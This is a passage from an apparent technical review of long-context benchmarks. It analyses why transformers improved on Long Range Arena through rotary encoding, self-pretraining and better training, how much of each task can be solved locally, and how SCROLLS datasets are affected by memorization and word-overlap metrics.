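| Image | 42.44 | 74.22 | 75.04 | 86.04 | 88.65 | 89.36 |
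| Pathfinder | 71.40 | 88.45 | 76.64 | 94.16 | 94.20 | 94.92 |
| Path-X | Chance | 87.73 | 84.72 | 92.98 | 96.35 | 96.94 |
| Average | 53.66 | 81.34 | 74.28 | 86.21 | 86.09 | 86.75 |

The self-pretrained rotary transformer beat both versions of S4 on ListOps, Text and Retrieval and lost to both on the three image tasks. MEGA had a higher average, 88.21, without pretraining.

### Which change did what

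The paper's opening chart, which Amos and colleagues reprinted in a 2025 summary for IJCAI, shows the transformer's average score rising from about 54 to 86 per cent. This 32.6-point increase has several causes, because the chart compares the small transformer of 2020 with the self-pretrained rotary model. The rotary model scored 74.28 when trained from scratch, 20.6 points above the 2020 average, and self-pretraining added the remaining 11.9. Self-pretraining added far more at the original model size, so the two improvements partly substitute for each other.

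Rotary encoding probably explains much of the gain on ListOps and Text for models trained from scratch, because the rotary models for these tasks have the same number of layers and features as the original ones. Coser and colleagues used Amos and colleagues' code with a sinusoidal encoding and obtained about 40 per cent on ListOps and 65 per cent on Text from scratch, compared with 47.90 and 79.08 per cent with rotary encoding.

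The results on Image conflict. Amos and colleagues' smallest rotary model, with about 100,000 parameters, scored 68.51 per cent when trained from scratch. Coser and colleagues' similarly small model scored 48.7 per cent with rotary encoding, slightly less than with sinusoidal encoding. Some other training setting must account for the difference, but neither paper identifies it.

The most striking from-scratch result is 84.72 per cent on Path-X, which the transformer reached by learning from the labels alone. It was slightly larger than the original, with five layers instead of four and a wider feed-forward network. Amos and colleagues also report that transformers trained from scratch on Path-X did not exceed 52 per cent accuracy even on the training images. Those models presumably lacked rotary encoding, which would make the encoding the most likely reason for the success.

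The model also did not need full attention. To save computation, Amos and colleagues split the 16,384 pixels into four blocks of 4,096, each covering 32 rows of the picture. Each block could attend only to itself and its neighbours, so information from the top quarter took three layers to reach the bottom quarter.

Self-pretraining takes extra computation, which could have produced the gains by itself. Amos and colleagues tested this possibility on two tasks by fixing the total number of passes through the training data at 150 for Image and 30 for Text. When they used a fifth of the passes for self-pretraining, the rotary transformer's accuracy rose from 75.04 to 84.45 per cent on Image and from 79.08 to 90.20 per cent on Text. Larger shares made little difference. S4 gained two points on Text and lost a fraction of a point on Image. Longer training therefore can't explain the transformer's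 improvement, at least on these tasks.

### Effects on other models

Self-pretraining helped S4 little on the standard tasks, but it raised S4's accuracy from 67.82 to 87.11 per cent on a harder version of Path-X, with pictures of 256 × 256 pixels (65,536 positions). The best earlier result was 63.1 per cent, from Dao and colleagues, who had also used training data from smaller pictures. Amos and colleagues did not run a transformer on this task because it would have needed too much computation. Full attention would require about 4.3 billion scores per head in each layer. The transformer therefore caught up in accuracy at lengths it could process, but S4 could still process longer inputs.

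The transformer still trailed S4 on recordings of spoken words, each presented as about 16,000 raw sound measurements. Self-pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 86.93 to 91.49 per cent, but S4 had reached 96.08 per cent without it.

Self-pretraining also made S4's special design less important. Amos and colleagues compared S4 with a diagonal linear recurrent network (DLR), which multiplies each number in its state by a learned factor and adds the new input. They started each model with either its designers' recommended values or random ones, and averaged the results on ListOps, Text, Image and Path-X.

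| Model and starting values | From scratch | Self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| S4, recommended | 82.85 | 84.47 |
| S4, random | 74.33 | 82.75 |
| DLR, recommended | 77.33 | 83.37 |
| DLR, random | 55.00 | 80.47 |

The best and worst combinations differ by nearly 28 points when trained from scratch, but only 4 after self-pretraining. Carefully chosen starting values had given the models a useful preference for certain patterns, and the models could learn most of that preference by filling in hidden elements instead. The convolution kernels that S4 learned during self-pretraining varied by task. On Text, they concentrated more on nearby characters than the standard HiPPO kernels do. On Path-X, they had peaks that matched the image's width of 128 pixels, so the model had learned the two-dimensional layout without any labels.

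Pretraining on other data was less effective. Amos and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 70M, a small language model pretrained on a large collection of English text, after changing its input to single characters and pixels. They reported an average of 68.04, against 62.76 for the same model trained from random weights, but the first figure counts Path-X as 50 per cent and the second leaves it out. On the other five tasks, the averages are 71.6 and 62.8, so pretraining on text added almost nine points. It also raised accuracy on Image from 52.55 to 67.41. However, Pythia only roughly matched the rotary transformer trained from scratch, which averages 72.2 on those five tasks, and was 13 points behind the self-pretrained one, which suggests that much of what helps on LRA is specific to the form of its inputs.

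### Why labels alone taught attention so little

Coser and colleagues studied what the models learn from filling in hidden elements. In one experiment, they trained transformers from scratch but left all the attention weights at their random starting values. Accuracy did not change on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, and it rose slightly on Image, from 50.3 to 53.5 per cent. It fell only on Pathfinder, from 67.2 to 50 per cent. This means that on four of the five tasks, ordinary training had made almost no use of attention, the mechanism that LRA was meant to compare.

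They then self-pretrained one-layer models and kept only the learned matrices that produce queries and keys, resetting everything else. These models did as well as fully self-pretrained ones, scoring 60.7 per cent on Image, compared with 48.6 for models trained from scratch. The self-pretrained matrices weighted attention towards nearby positions, whereas the random ones had spread it almost evenly.

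Part of the reason lies in how the classifier works. It averages the outputs at all L positions into one vector before choosing a label. If aᵢⱼ is the attention that position i gives to position j, and Xⱼ is the content at j, the average output of a simple attention layer is

(1/L) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼXⱼ = (1/L) Σⱼ (Σᵢ aᵢⱼ) Xⱼ

The sum in brackets is the total attention that position j receives. Suppose attention starts out even, and every position then shifts a little towards its neighbours. Each position gains attention from nearby positions and loses it from distant ones, so the totals barely change. The average therefore stays about the same, and the labels give no signal that the shift was useful. When the task is to fill in a hidden pixel, the same shift helps immediately because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Coser and colleagues proved a version of this for a single simplified layer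 whose attention does not depend on the input. Real transformers have more layers and nonlinear steps, so the proof identifies one obstacle but may not cover the others.

Amos and colleagues had attributed the gains to better generalization, while Coser and colleagues stress difficulty in training. Their own figures support both explanations. On Image, self-pretraining raised training accuracy from 88 to 96 per cent and accuracy on new photographs from 50 to 72. Pretraining on Pathfinder drawings instead raised training accuracy to 97 per cent, but accuracy on new photographs to only 57. Almost any pretraining made the photographs easier to fit, but most of the improvement on new ones required pretraining on photographs.

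Most tasks needed few passes through the data. Ten passes gave nearly the full benefit on Image and ListOps. Accuracy on Pathfinder improved slowly, from 67 per cent to 73 after 100 passes and 85 after 200.

### Better training without a pretraining phase

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, got similar results in a single phase of training. They reasoned that the transformer was flexible enough to fit accidental patterns in LRA's small training sets, and they used a different remedy for each kind of data:

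- For Image, they trained on altered copies of the photographs, using a method adapted from AutoAugment, an established set of picture transformations.
- For ListOps, they shuffled the items in each list, which never changes the answer. The 17-symbol example from the LRA paper can be written in 172,800 ways.
- For Pathfinder, they added the easy and intermediate examples that come with LRA but that researchers normally leave out. This tripled the training data, and they cut the number of passes from 200 to 67 to keep the amount of training the same.
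- For Text and Retrieval, they hid or replaced 30 per cent of the characters and trained the model to restore them while it learned the labels. The quantity it minimised was the sum of the errors on the two tasks.

With rotary encoding, their transformer averaged 85.69 per cent on five tasks, compared with 84.86 for Amos and colleagues' self-pretrained model. They did not run Path-X because they lacked the computing power, so their result does not cover LRA's longest inputs. Their score of 96.28 per cent on Pathfinder is also hard to compare with scores from models trained only on the difficult set, because of the additional training examples.

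They then varied the positional encoding and removed the training methods:

| Task | Rotary, ordinary training | Learned vectors, new training | Sinusoidal, new training | Rotary, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 43.90 | 41.30 | 47.55 | 62.90 |
| Text | 69.73 | 64.49 | 88.47 | 90.33 |
| Retrieval | 85.34 | 83.31 | 87.06 | 90.80 |
| Image | 58.84 | 67.87 | 85.52 | 88.15 |
| Pathfinder | 67.09 | 90.48 | 92.81 | 96.28 |
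| Average | 64.98 | 69.49 | 80.28 | 85.69 |

The transformer needed both a suitable position encoding and better training. Rotary encoding with ordinary training averaged about 65 per cent, and the new training with learned position vectors reached only 69 per cent. Rotary encoding beat sinusoidal encoding by 5.4 points on average, but more than half of that gain came from ListOps, and the gap on the other four tasks averaged about three points.

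Models that already had strong preferences about position gained almost nothing. With the new training, S4 moved from 84.03 to 84.19, while S5 and MEGA scored slightly lower than in their original papers. (Miralles-González and colleagues had changed some of those models' settings, so the small losses may mean little.)

The same methods worked for gMLP, a network without attention that mixes information across positions with a learned convolution. The convolution's kernel is as long as the input, and nothing forces its weights to fade with distance. gMLP averaged 85.98 on LRA, higher than S4 or S5. Li and colleagues had argued that long convolutions succeed on LRA when they have few parameters and weights that decay. The gMLP result shows that built-in decay is unnecessary if training is good enough. It is weaker evidence on whether few parameters are needed, because each layer learned only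 two kernels (four for ListOps) and reused them across 256 features.

### Building the preference into attention

If the transformer lacks a useful preference for nearby positions, a designer can also add one directly, as Zimerman and Wolf (2024) tried in *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*. They argued that transformers can represent the solutions to long-range tasks but overfit, and they proved that one attention layer with enough heads and features can reproduce any state space layer. They identified two properties that the successful models share: their weights fade with distance and vary smoothly from one position to the next.

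Local and Smooth attention (LaS) multiplies the score between positions i and j by e^(−α|i−j|) before the softmax, then replaces each resulting weight with an average over neighbouring positions. The decay rate α differs between heads, and one head has α = 0, so its scores do not decay. At α = 0.01, a score at distance 100 shrinks to 37 per cent of its original size. Even a score that shrinks to zero gets a positive weight from the softmax, so the decay makes a head less selective about distant positions without cutting them off.

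LaS averaged 73.99 per cent on five tasks, 12 points more than the best earlier transformer in Zimerman and Wolf's comparison but 10 points less than S4. Zimerman and Wolf also tested its two changes, decay and smoothing, separately on four tasks, using a version that needs less computation because it attends only within blocks of 128 positions. Decay alone scored 63.2 per cent, smoothing alone 66.0 and both together 68.5. On Pathfinder, the block version scored 54.61 per cent, against 81.62 for full LaS attention, since a block covers only four rows of the picture.

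The added preferences can also hurt performance. On an artificial task that requires selecting particular elements from a sequence, LaS scored 0.78 out of 1, while ordinary attention scored 0.97. Coser and colleagues found a similar problem with ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention score. When ALiBi replaced the sinusoidal encoding in small models trained from scratch, it raised Image accuracy from 50 to 56 per cent but left Pathfinder accuracy at chance. Self-pretraining has the advantage that the model can learn a different preference for each task.

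### Whether the new methods broke the test

None of the improved transformers is a valid entry under LRA's rules on pretraining, data augmentation and model size. Self-pretraining narrows the differences between architectures, so Amos and colleagues arguably removed what LRA was designed to measure.

But the S4 results did not strictly follow the rules either, since Gu and colleagues chose the model's size and training length for each task. The methods also depart from the rules to different degrees. Self-pretraining uses the same inputs and labels as every other entry, and it still helped in the equal-compute check. Shuffling ListOps lists gives the model a fact about arithmetic that it would otherwise have to learn, and altering photographs relies on knowing which changes preserve a picture's meaning. The easier Pathfinder drawings are additional labelled examples. Self-pretraining is therefore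 the fairest basis for comparing architectures, and it is the only one of these methods tested on Path-X.

The differences that pretraining narrowed were real, but they mostly concerned how much a model learns from a limited number of labels. Trained from scratch on Image, an S4 model with about 100,000 parameters reached 81.36 per cent, while a rotary transformer with 10 million reached 77.88. Someone with few labelled examples and no time for pretraining would have good reason to choose S4. A low from-scratch score is much weaker evidence about long-range ability, because the same transformer can do well on the same task after it has learned from the unlabelled inputs. Miralles-González and colleagues recommend standard training methods against overfitting, so that researchers can measure data efficiency separately from long-range ability.

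Some researchers still use the older procedure. *Preconditioned Attention* (2026) tests a modified Nyströmformer on five LRA tasks with the 2021 training settings and reports higher accuracy on all five. With those settings, a model may score higher because it learns faster from labels. Repeating the comparison after self-pretraining would show whether the advantage lasts.

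## How much of Long Range Arena can be solved from nearby information

The improved transformers showed that a low LRA score can result from poor training, but not whether the tasks need distant information at all. To test this, Miralles-González and colleagues trained a convolutional network in the same January 2025 paper that could combine only nearby elements. On the two natural-text tasks, it nearly matched MEGA, although its layers never connected characters more than 16 positions apart.

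### A network with a short reach

A convolution with a kernel of size K combines K neighbouring positions, so a kernel of 5 covers the position itself and two on each side. The next layer does the same with the results, which lets information travel another two positions. After n layers, information has reached each position from as far away as

reach = n × (K − 1)/2

in either direction. Miralles-González and colleagues used four layers for the Text and Retrieval tasks, so a kernel of 5 gives a reach of 4 × 2 = 8 bytes. Each output then depends on a window of 17 bytes, just enough for the phrase "a wonderful film". The other tasks had six layers and a reach of 12.

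The table gives the smallest and largest of the six kernel sizes they tried. The last column is the kernel-61 model's margin over guessing as a share of MEGA's, taking the accuracy of guessing as 10 per cent on Image and ListOps and 50 per cent on the other tasks.

| Task | Reach, kernel 5 | Accuracy, kernel 5 | Reach, kernel 61 | Accuracy, kernel 61 | MEGA | Share of MEGA's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
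| Text | 8 | 88.96 | 120 | 85.41 | 90.43 | 88% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 90.32 | 120 | 89.04 | 91.25 | 95% |
| Image | 12 | 46.63 | 180 | 83.62 | 90.44 | 92% |
| ListOps | 12 | 45.24 | 180 | 52.73 | 63.14 | 80% |
| Pathfinder | 12 | 51.80 | 180 | 72.28 | 96.01 | 48% |

On film reviews, the model with a kernel size of 5 scored higher than S4 (86.82 per cent) and 23 points higher than the best transformer of 2020. Increasing the kernel size to 7 widened the window to 25 bytes and raised accuracy to 90.61 per cent, slightly above MEGA.

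Wider kernels than that lowered accuracy on Text, probably because the larger model overfitted the training set of only 25,000 reviews. Each layer's convolution has about 160,000 weights with a kernel of 5 and two million with a kernel of 61. The drop in accuracy therefore does not mean that distant text is harmful.

The convolutional models apparently used the paper's improved training. On Pathfinder, for example, they trained for 67 passes, as the researchers did with their enlarged training set. The 23-point lead over the transformers of 2020 is therefore not a fair comparison of architectures. The convolutional results still show that a model can reach about 90 per cent on Text without relating distant parts of a review to each other.

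### How local clues add up

A window of 17 bytes can hardly reveal whether a whole review is positive. The model has to combine its outputs from all positions before it chooses a label. The transformer and gMLP in the same study do this by averaging, and the convolutional model presumably does too. If hᵢ is the output at position i, L the number of positions and w the weights of a final linear layer, the score is

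w · (1/L) Σ hᵢ = (1/L) Σ (w · hᵢ)

Each position thus produces a score from its own small window, and the model adds up the scores, so it uses evidence from the entire review. If six windows contain praise worth +2 each and three contain criticism worth −2 each, the total is +6 and the model labels the review positive.

The model cannot use one passage to reinterpret another. If a review opens with "everyone told me this was wonderful" and ends 500 bytes later with "they were wrong", the model still counts "wonderful" as praise. Such reviews exist, but judging by the scores, they are too rare to affect accuracy much.

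The same applies to Retrieval, where averaging gives a rough record of which words each paper uses, which is probably enough to match papers by topic. The small-kernel results therefore show that the text tasks require little interaction between distant passages, but not that the first few words of each document are enough.

### Where short kernels fall short

Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that a limit of 30 positions per layer is enough to get "fairly close" to the best results on every task. Their table supports this for Text, Retrieval and Image but not for Pathfinder or ListOps. They report each score as a percentage of MEGA's, which overstates performance on Pathfinder, where the kernel-61 model gets 75 per cent of MEGA's score but guessing would get 52 per cent.

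The model is also less local than its limit of 30 per layer suggests, because over six layers each position can draw on 361 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, about a third. The narrower kernels are better evidence of how much of Image can be solved from nearby information. With a kernel of 11, the reach over all six layers is 30 pixels in each direction, so no position receives information from the pixel directly above or below it, 32 places away. Accuracy was still 64.47 per cent, 20 points higher than any transformer's in 2020, although altered copies of the training pictures probably helped.

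On Pathfinder, by contrast, accuracy stayed between 51 and 52 per cent for every kernel size from 5 to 31, then jumped to 72.28 per cent at 61. A kernel of 31 reaches 90 positions in each direction, which is less than three rows of the picture, while a kernel of 61 reaches between five and six rows. The curves apparently extend too far for the shorter reach to help.

Unlike the others, the Pathfinder model also had filters that each combined only 4 of the 128 features. This left it with far fewer weights, which might explain some of its shortfall. But gMLP scored 97.26 per cent with two full-length kernels per layer, so the Pathfinder model's lack of reach is the more likely explanation, though gMLP also multiplies features together in a way that the convolutional model does not.

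This makes Pathfinder the best evidence that LRA contains any long-range task. But a network with enough short-kernel layers might solve it, as Linsley and colleagues' recurrent network solved the original version.

### Skewed answers in ListOps

ListOps expressions contain random digits, but their answers are far from evenly distributed. The largest of k random digits is 9 unless all k of them are smaller, so the probability of a 9 is

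1 − 0.9ᵏ

MAX returns 9 for 41 per cent of lists of five random digits and 65 per cent of lists of ten. MIN returns 0 just as often, and MEDIAN tends to return the middle digits. Only SUM_MOD returns every digit about equally often.

In an appendix, Miralles-González and colleagues work out how accurate a model can be with this knowledge alone. Always answering 0, or always answering 9, is right about 17 per cent of the time. Choosing 0, 4 or 9 according to the outermost operator raises this to about 36 per cent, close to the 37.25 per cent that Chen had calculated.

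These two figures match the two groups of ListOps scores from 2020, near 17 and 36 per cent. The gap that decided the first LRA ranking may therefore reflect only whether a model had learned to use the first symbol.

Later models learned more than this. The kernel-5 network scored 45.24 per cent with a reach of 12 symbols. One way to do this is to look at the first few digits after the opening operator. If an expression begins with MAX and one of the digits in its own list is a 9, the answer is 9, whatever comes later. If the first digits are all small, a lower answer becomes a little more likely. Miralles-González and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a transformer with about 63 per cent accuracy, which seemed to have learned when to reject the most common answer and predict a higher or lower one.

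That transformer still guessed at random when the outermost operator was SUM_MOD. If such expressions make up a quarter of the test, it must have been right on about 81 per cent of the others to reach 63 per cent overall. SUM_MOD is the only one of the four operations in which changing any one item always changes the result, whereas a maximum often depends on a single digit. The best models thus gained all their accuracy on the operations that allow shortcuts and learned nothing useful about the one that requires the whole list.

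The researchers acknowledge that it is uncertain how much of the progress from 37 to 63 per cent comes from short-range patterns, but their table allows a rough estimate. Accuracy was about 53 per cent with a reach of 60 symbols and did not improve significantly at 180. gMLP scored 62.45 per cent with its full-length kernels. If the baseline is guessing from the outermost operator, short-range patterns account for about 60 per cent of the improvement. The rest may depend on longer distances or on differences between the networks.

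### What counts as near

A reach of 8 bytes was enough on Text, although Tay and colleagues had measured a high "required attention span" for that task. This supports their caution that a better model might need only shorter ranges.

Another early hint came from *Multi Resolution Analysis (MRA) for Approximate Self-Attention* (2022), which reports that Longformer's accuracy on Image rose from 39.52 to 42.71 per cent when its attention window shrank from 256 to 64 pixels. An ordinary transformer, which attends to the whole picture, scored 38.5. The paper advises caution in interpreting LRA scores because the datasets are small, and adds a test on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

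The convolution kernels that S4 learned during self-pretraining point in the same direction, since those for Text were more local than HiPPO's. For each distance l, Amos and colleagues took the largest absolute weight in any feature's kernel,

K_max(l) = max over features c of |K_c(l)|

which limits how strongly an input l positions away can affect a layer's output. With the standard HiPPO starting values, this quantity fades at a fixed rate whatever the data, while in the learned kernels the rate varied between tasks and layers. This evidence is less direct than the kernel experiment, because the researchers examined the kernels before fine-tuning. The model had so far learned only to restore hidden characters, which depends mostly on the neighbouring ones.

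The Path-X kernels have peaks at a distance of 128, the width of the picture. Weights at this distance connect vertically neighbouring pixels, which are far apart in the sequence only because the picture is flattened row by row.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) bases a definition on this observation. It argues that long-range dependency arises from both the task and the layout in which a model computes it. It calls the dependency a "mirage" if it disappears in another layout and the task then also has a simpler solution that generalizes better.

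Much of the distance between related pixels in LRA's Image task comes from flattening the picture into a sequence, and it disappears when a convolutional network receives the picture as a grid. Splitting words into bytes similarly puts related parts of the input further apart in the Text task. In Pathfinder, flattening separates neighbouring dashes that belong together, but the two ends of a long curve are far apart in the picture as well.

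### How researchers used LRA in 2025 and 2026

The findings have had little visible effect on how researchers use the benchmark. Several papers from 2026 still present the tasks as tests of long-range ability. *MixFormer* (2026) describes them as having "pronounced long-sequence dependencies" and cites its model's top average as evidence that the model handles such dependencies well. The model came first on ListOps, Text and Retrieval and second on Image and Pathfinder. Two of its three wins are on the tasks where a 17-byte window is enough. *Flexformer* (2026) uses the same five tasks to test another attention method whose computation grows in proportion to input length. *LapMerge* (2026) also uses them, to test a method that merges each sequence into a tenth as many tokens before computing most of the attention.

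Some papers use only the Long Range Arena tasks that depend least on distance. *Gaussian Mixture Attention* (2026) ranks methods only by ListOps and Text. On Text its method scores 64.97 per cent, against 64.88 for the Linear Transformer, a lead of 0.09 points that is smaller than the ±0.13 margin on the Linear Transformer's result. *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention* (November 2026) tests long-range ability with the same two tasks but adds a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find a particular item among distractors in an input of about 8,000 tokens.

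Other papers compare new methods only with other efficient transformers. *LUNA* (2025) introduces a kernel method that learns how to transform its queries and keys, and reports an average of 65.44 per cent, the best among efficient transformers. Its table omits S4 and MEGA, and the paper doesn't cite the locality experiment or the work on self-pretraining. LUNA leads the next model by 2.5 points, and about four fifths of that lead comes from the Image task, where it scores 64.32. The convolutional network with a reach of 30 pixels had scored 64.47 on the same task, though with better training.

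Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention*, addressed half of the criticism by replacing training from scratch with Amos and colleagues' pretraining and fine-tuning, arguing that this better reflects how transformers behave in practice. Ordinary attention then had the highest average, 69.90 per cent, and their own efficient method, LLoPS, came second with 67.16. This agrees with experience with large language models, where efficient attention is usually somewhat less accurate.

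But Qin and colleagues do not discuss whether the tasks require distant information. Their comparison also mixes training conditions, because they used the best available score for each competing method, including scores from older papers. For example, PolaFormer's scores on Text, Retrieval and Pathfinder are identical to those in LUNA's table.

Puri and colleagues, who develop attention methods for simulating physical systems, acknowledge this most clearly. In 2025, they took the LRA results of their model FLARE as evidence that its design also suited "heterogeneous long-range tasks". When they presented its successor, FLARE++, in August 2026, they cited the locality experiment and used LRA only to check whether the design worked outside physics. The average LRA score rose from 58.08 to 61.60 per cent.

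Their two papers also show that baseline scores are still unstable. In the first, linear attention scored 9.86 per cent on Image, no better than guessing. In the second, it scored 34.66 per cent. This raised its average by five points, more than the gain from FLARE to FLARE++.

The next table compares recent scores on ListOps and Text with those of the smallest convolutional network. The deeper transformer is a baseline from *Closing the Loop*, and the table shows its best result on each task.

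| Model | Year | ListOps | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, kernel 5 | 2025 | 45.24 | 88.96 |
| LUNA | 2025 | 38.94 | 73.41 |
| FLARE++ | 2026 | 38.05 | 66.56 |
| LLoPS | 2026 | 48.29 | 73.94 |
| Ordinary attention, tested with LLoPS | 2026 | 48.49 | 82.96 |
| Deeper transformer | 2026 | 42.0 | 70.3 |

On Text, every attention model in the table scores at least six points below the convolutional network. All of them have access to the information that the network used, but they differ in how well they learn to recognise words and phrases from a small set of labelled reviews. A lead of a few points on Text is therefore little evidence that a model is better at using distant information. On ListOps, LUNA and FLARE++ score within two points of the rule based on the first symbol.

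The state space model in *WaveSSM* (2026) favours local patterns more strongly than S4 does. It beat S4 on ListOps, Text, Retrieval and Image, but some versions failed to scale to Pathfinder and none could handle Path-X. The paper suggests a trade-off between a preference for local patterns and the ability to use very distant ones. These results would be expected if Pathfinder and Path-X are the only LRA tasks that depend heavily on distant information. An average over all the tasks would partly hide this difference between them.

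### Proposals for a better test

Miralles-González and colleagues call for a redesign of LRA but leave the details to others. They recommend synthetic tasks such as Pathfinder, which was the hardest to solve with short kernels and lets designers control how far apart the relevant information is by changing the length of the curves. They consider natural language a poor choice for a small benchmark because it is hard to write tasks that require distant text but little computing power. They think simplified artificial languages are probably better. They also want researchers to consider whether a model's built-in biases happen to suit the tasks before interpreting its score.

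Their experiment suggests that designers could also train a short-kernel network on every proposed task and drop or revise any task it solves. This check would have excluded Text and Retrieval from LRA. It would not be enough on its own, because a model can also gain accuracy from an uneven distribution of answers, as in ListOps. Balancing the answers for each outermost operator would remove the simplest of these shortcuts.

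None of the 2026 papers discussed here uses a corrected version of LRA. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes a possible replacement, a competition to compare transformers, Mamba and hybrids of the two on synthetic sequences. A program generates the sequences with adjustable statistical properties and can imitate how information is spread over long stretches of human language. Early tests identified points at which different architectures begin to fail. The designers set the strength of the long-range dependencies themselves, so they do not have to infer it from a trained model's attention. Because the sequences do not reproduce the meaning of language, they can test whether a model carries information over a distance but not whether it understands a long document.

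## What the SCROLLS datasets still test in models with very long context windows

In 2023, GPT-4 could process only the opening of a typical NarrativeQA story. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models have context windows of up to a million tokens, many times the length of almost any SCROLLS document. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives token counts for several of the datasets as they appear in ZeroSCROLLS, with a maximum of about 11,000 for QuALITY texts, 12,000 for Qasper papers and 33,000 for government reports. Only NarrativeQA has documents that take up much of a modern window, with a median of 73,000 tokens and a maximum of 518,000.

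Models with very long context windows can fit the whole document. What the scores still measure depends on whether a model can answer without the document, whether good answers get high scores, and how much of the text the answer requires.

### Later benchmarks that reuse the datasets

Later benchmarks reused individual SCROLLS datasets rather than the whole suite. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) combines 21 tasks in English and Chinese, including 200 test examples each from NarrativeQA, Qasper, GovReport and QMSum. It keeps F1 for the questions but scores summaries with ROUGE-L alone instead of the geometric mean of three ROUGE scores. Its NarrativeQA stories are also shorter, averaging 18,409 words against 51,653 in SCROLLS. When an input is too long for a model, LongBench removes the middle, so even a model with a small window receives the end of the story, whereas ZeroSCROLLS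 cuts off the end. NarrativeQA scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

L-Eval, from the same year, includes 202 QuALITY questions. According to Yen and colleagues, it uses a language model to compare the outputs of two models at a time and reports how often each one wins. This win rate does not use the reference answers and is meaningful only relative to the other model. In 2023, general models scored low on GovReport partly because their summaries were too short, and L-Eval addresses this by giving models a target output length.

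For HELMET, Yen and colleagues wanted inputs of up to 131,072 tokens and kept only NarrativeQA of the SCROLLS datasets. They cut each story off at one of five lengths, starting at 8,192 tokens, to measure how scores change as a model receives more of the story. Every prompt also includes two worked examples to show the expected form of the answer. GPT-4o grades the answers.

*LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of NarrativeQA that keeps the books at full length. Its test set has 138 of those books and 3,785 questions, with no film scripts or plays.

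### Recent scores

Model developers seldom report results on these datasets. According to Yen and colleagues, the developers of Gemini 1.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 published results on synthetic tests but on none of the ZeroSCROLLS datasets. Scores for the leading models of late 2026 are therefore scarce, and all the scores given here are for older models.

*PonsRAG* (2026) introduces a system that searches long stories for relevant passages. For comparison, it also tests GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on NarrativeQA with up to 128,000 tokens of each document. The model's F1 was 27.29, and 7 per cent of its answers matched a reference exactly. In 2023, GPT-4 had scored 27.6 with a window of 8,192 tokens. GPT-4o-mini could take in most stories whole, but it scored no higher than GPT-4, which mostly received only their openings. This is a reason to look closely at the scoring, but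 it does not show that the extra text was useless, because the models differ and the questions may too.

GPT-4 was already within about four points of human readers on QuALITY in 2023, so the dataset leaves little room to distinguish stronger models. Qasper left more room, since the best model in *ZeroSCROLLS* was about 11 points behind human readers.

SCROLLS and ZeroSCROLLS both have public leaderboards, but some recent studies calculate their own scores on questions whose answers are already public. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tests whether a model can store a document in a small set of added weights. It uses QuALITY's validation set and 40 NarrativeQA documents of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) tests a retrieval system on 2,523 QuALITY questions, the same number as in the training set. These results are not ranked on either leaderboard,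 and the models' pretraining data may have included the answers.

### Answering from memory

Training data may also include the documents themselves, since many are public books, scripts and reports. NarrativeQA is especially exposed because its question writers worked from Wikipedia summaries, so a model that has memorized a summary may be able to answer without using the full text.

Bai and colleagues tested this by giving models only the questions. They also gave them a few retrieved passages, about 1,500 words in total, or as much of the document as would fit. The table gives F1 scores, and the retrieval scores are for the best of six methods in each case.

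| Model | NarrativeQA, no text | NarrativeQA, passages | NarrativeQA, document | Qasper, no text | Qasper, passages | Qasper, document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 4.7 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 12.4 | 39.6 | 43.3 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 8.9 | 19.4 | 21.1 | 14.2 | 33.3 | 31.5 |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 7.9 | 20.0 | 18.7 | 12.5 | 25.7 | 19.2 |

Without the document, scores fell sharply on both datasets. The 12 to 14 points that remain on Qasper do not necessarily come from memory, because about a tenth of its questions have no answer in the paper and a model that always replied "unanswerable" would score about 10. By contrast, on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-3.5 still scored 31.7 without the documents, down from 51.6 with them.

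The NarrativeQA figures may understate what the models remembered, because Bai and colleagues gave them only the question. Even someone who knows a story by heart can't answer "Where does the doctor live?" without knowing which story the question is about. *Long-Span Question-Answering* (2024) uses a better prompt for testing memory, which withholds the text but names the book or film.

The models in the table are also small or old by current standards. *NovelQA* (2024), which is not part of SCROLLS, tested GPT-4 on questions about well-known novels. Without the text of the novels, GPT-4 answered 60.94 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and 34.30 per cent when it had to write the answer itself. Prior knowledge of the books could also raise scores on the more famous ones in NarrativeQA. Prior knowledge is a smaller problem in *LongBench v2* (2024), which has newly written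 questions. Most models scored 25 to 30 per cent on it without the documents, about the same as guessing.

Even a model that can't answer questions without the document may benefit from having seen it in training. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) makes this objection to tests that withhold the document. The model's memory of a plot may be too vague to produce an answer but still help it find the right chapter. The paper considers novels published after a model's training data ends to be the safest material, though such a test needs constant updating. The chance that a model has seen the SCROLLS documents in training can only grow with time.

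Researchers can reduce the problem without giving up old texts. Qin and colleagues removed every question that a screening model could answer without the document. Another long-text benchmark, ∞Bench, replaces the names in its novels. Running either procedure on NarrativeQA with a current model would show how many of its questions still require reading the text.

### Correct answers with low scores

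F1 and ROUGE reward shared wording, so Bonomo and colleagues tested whether these and other automatic scores rank models in the same order as people do on their cleaned NarrativeQA books. All the scores based on shared words, including F1 and ROUGE-L, agreed poorly with the human ranking. Language models acting as judges, even small open ones, could agree strongly with it.

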